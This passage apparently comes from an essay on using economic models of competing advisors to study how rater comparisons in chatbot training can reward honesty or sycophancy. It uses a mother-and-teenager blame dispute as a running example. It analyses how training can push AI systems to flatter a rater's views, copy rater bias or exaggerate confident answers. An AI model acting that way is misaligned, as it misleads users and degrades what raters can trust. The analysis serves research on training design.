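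Rivals are most useful to a moral judge's audience when they expose facts. A second chatbot can't prove that the mother was at fault, but it can point out that the first one never mentioned her promise to cook, which she can check in her messages. Gentzkow and Shapiro observe that a competitor who wants to damage another's reputation has a reason to lie when nobody can check its report. If it must supply proof, and finding proof takes effort, it will make that effort only when it has a real error to expose. A developer could therefore reward competing judges for finding omissions in each other's answers, but not for merely disagreeing.

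### Choosing between an informed speaker and an uninformed one

Competition takes a different form when a rater sees two answers side by side and must choose one. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, by the economists Johannes Hörner and Paula Onuchic, shows that such a choice can keep a well-informed speaker honest even when the rater never learns the truth. They apply this result mainly to the comparisons developers use to train chatbots.

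In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows the number, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. Both know who is who, but the judge doesn't. Each speaker gives an answer and wants the judge to choose it, and the judge wants to choose the expert's.

The judge also has her own signal, which is the true number plus an error. Suppose the error is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. An answer is plausible if it lies within 0.5 of her signal. If her signal is 0.3, for example, she can rule out −0.4 but not 0.7. The true number is always plausible, so when only one answer is plausible, she knows it came from the expert.

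The difficulty arises when both answers pass and she has to toss a coin, as we'll suppose she does. The quack can't know her signal, so he wants the answer most likely to seem plausible. An answer of 0 passes half the time, because signals on either side can support it, while an answer of 1 passes only a quarter of the time. With the coin toss, 0 wins 25% of the time and 1 wins 12.5%, so the quack moves his answer toward the middle. Ottaviani and Sørensen found this pull toward the audience's prior, and Hörner and Onuchic interpret it as sycophancy.

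The judge can remove that pull by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. "Extreme" here means only that an answer is less likely to seem plausible in advance. The bonus has to offset the lower chance of passing exactly. These figures come from their formula:

| Quack's answer | Chance that it seems plausible | Chance that she chooses it if it does | Overall chance of winning |
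|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| 1 | 25% | 83% | 21% |

The quack now gains nothing by giving moderate answers. In equilibrium, he spreads his answers over the whole range, just as the true numbers are spread. So when both answers are plausible, the judge has no reason to think either speaker is more likely to be the expert, and she can favour the extreme one without lowering her chance of picking the expert.

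The expert does best by telling the truth, and so has no reason to copy this boldness. The bonus only makes up for the average risk that a bold guess will fail the judge's test, and the expert can avoid that risk by reporting the true number. If the true number is 0.2, an answer of 0.2 always passes, whereas 0.9 fails 70% of the time.

The judge identifies the expert for certain 58% of the time and chooses correctly 79% of the time overall. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other arrangement, including a longer debate or a rule she commits to in advance, would do better.

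The freedom to choose is essential. Suppose a developer asked raters how likely each answer was to come from the better-informed system, and rewarded the systems accordingly. Two plausible answers would get equal rewards, as with the coin toss, and the pull toward the middle would return.

But a judge doesn't have to favour the extreme answer. A rater can settle close calls by choosing the answer she likes better without, as far as she can tell, losing any accuracy, and this again rewards advisors for conforming to her views. A developer might prevent this by having raters mark only which answers are plausible and letting a program settle the close calls.

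The expert stays honest under several changes to the model, but the quack's answers become less spread out. If true answers are usually moderate, the quack avoids extreme ones. If the judge starts out trusting one speaker more, that speaker gives safer answers when he is the quack. The proof also covers an imperfect expert and a quack with some information, as long as the quack's information is only a degraded version of the expert's. It no longer works if each has noticed something the other missed, which may well be true of two AI judges trained on different material.

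### When the rater has only an opinion

The result depends on the judge having a signal that tracks the truth. People often have such a signal about the news. Hörner and Onuchic cite a survey by Angelucci and Prat in which people tried to pick true political stories from false ones. Their choices depended partly on whether a story suited their politics, but differences in social and economic background mattered up to ten times as much. Hörner and Onuchic suggest that these differences partly reflect what people already knew.

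The mother has a signal of this kind about some things. She knows when she left the house, so she can reject an answer that gets it wrong. Her sense of how much she was to blame is less useful. Let −1 mean that the teenager was entirely at fault and 1 that she was. Suppose she puts the blame at −0.3 and rejects any answer more than 0.5 away, but her view has no connection with the truth. If every value is equally likely to be true, she rejects the expert's honest answer half the time. A quack who guesses her view and repeats it always passes. If she settles close calls by coin toss, she chooses the quack 75% of the time. (These are new calculations, as are those that follow.)

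Favouring extreme answers can't solve this problem, because the person comparing the advisors applies that rule only to answers she already finds plausible. The comparison now tests for agreement with her, so the expert would also do better to report her opinion.

Most people's moral reactions probably contain some evidence and some bias. Suppose the mother's signal follows the truth but is always shifted 0.3 in her own favour, and she doesn't realise it. Away from the ends of the scale, she now finds an honest answer plausible only 70% of the time but always finds one shifted 0.3 toward her plausible, so the expert gains by copying her bias. If all raters share a bias toward parents, comparing answers will pass it on to even the best-informed system.

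### When both answers come from the same model

The model also requires exactly one speaker to be better informed. But in ordinary training, a rater often compares two drafts from the same AI system, both based on the same information. A bonus for extremity can then reward a draft for being more extreme even though it is no better informed.

Suppose the system has the correct answer, 0.5, and writes one draft that reports it and another that exaggerates it to 0.6. The judge's signal is again off by at most 0.5, so the honest draft is always plausible and the exaggerated one is plausible 90% of the time. When both are plausible, one version of Hörner and Onuchic's rule, which looks only at the more extreme of the two, would choose 0.6 about 67% of the time. The exaggerated draft therefore wins about 61% of all comparisons. As the earlier calculations for agreement showed, training can turn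 a preference of that size into a strong tendency, in this case to exaggerate.

The opposite happens when the system knows nothing. Suppose one draft guesses 0 and the other guesses 1. These are so far apart that the judge almost never finds both plausible, so the bonus almost never applies. If she tosses a coin when neither is plausible, 0 wins 62.5% of the time. The same rule can train a system to exaggerate what it knows and to give safe answers when it is guessing.

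On a moral question, an extreme answer can also be flattering. Telling the mother that she bears no blame is as extreme as telling her that she bears all of it. A rater who follows the rule might choose an answer that clears her completely over one that criticizes her mildly and accurately.

A developer could instead make one copy of the system strictly better informed than another, as the model requires. One copy could read both the mother's and the teenager's accounts, while the other read only the mother's. The developer could then measure how often raters choose the better-informed copy's answer. If they choose it no more than half the time, their comparisons aren't rewarding the extra information. This would test only whether raters recognise an answer based on more facts, because both copies could still weigh those facts badly.
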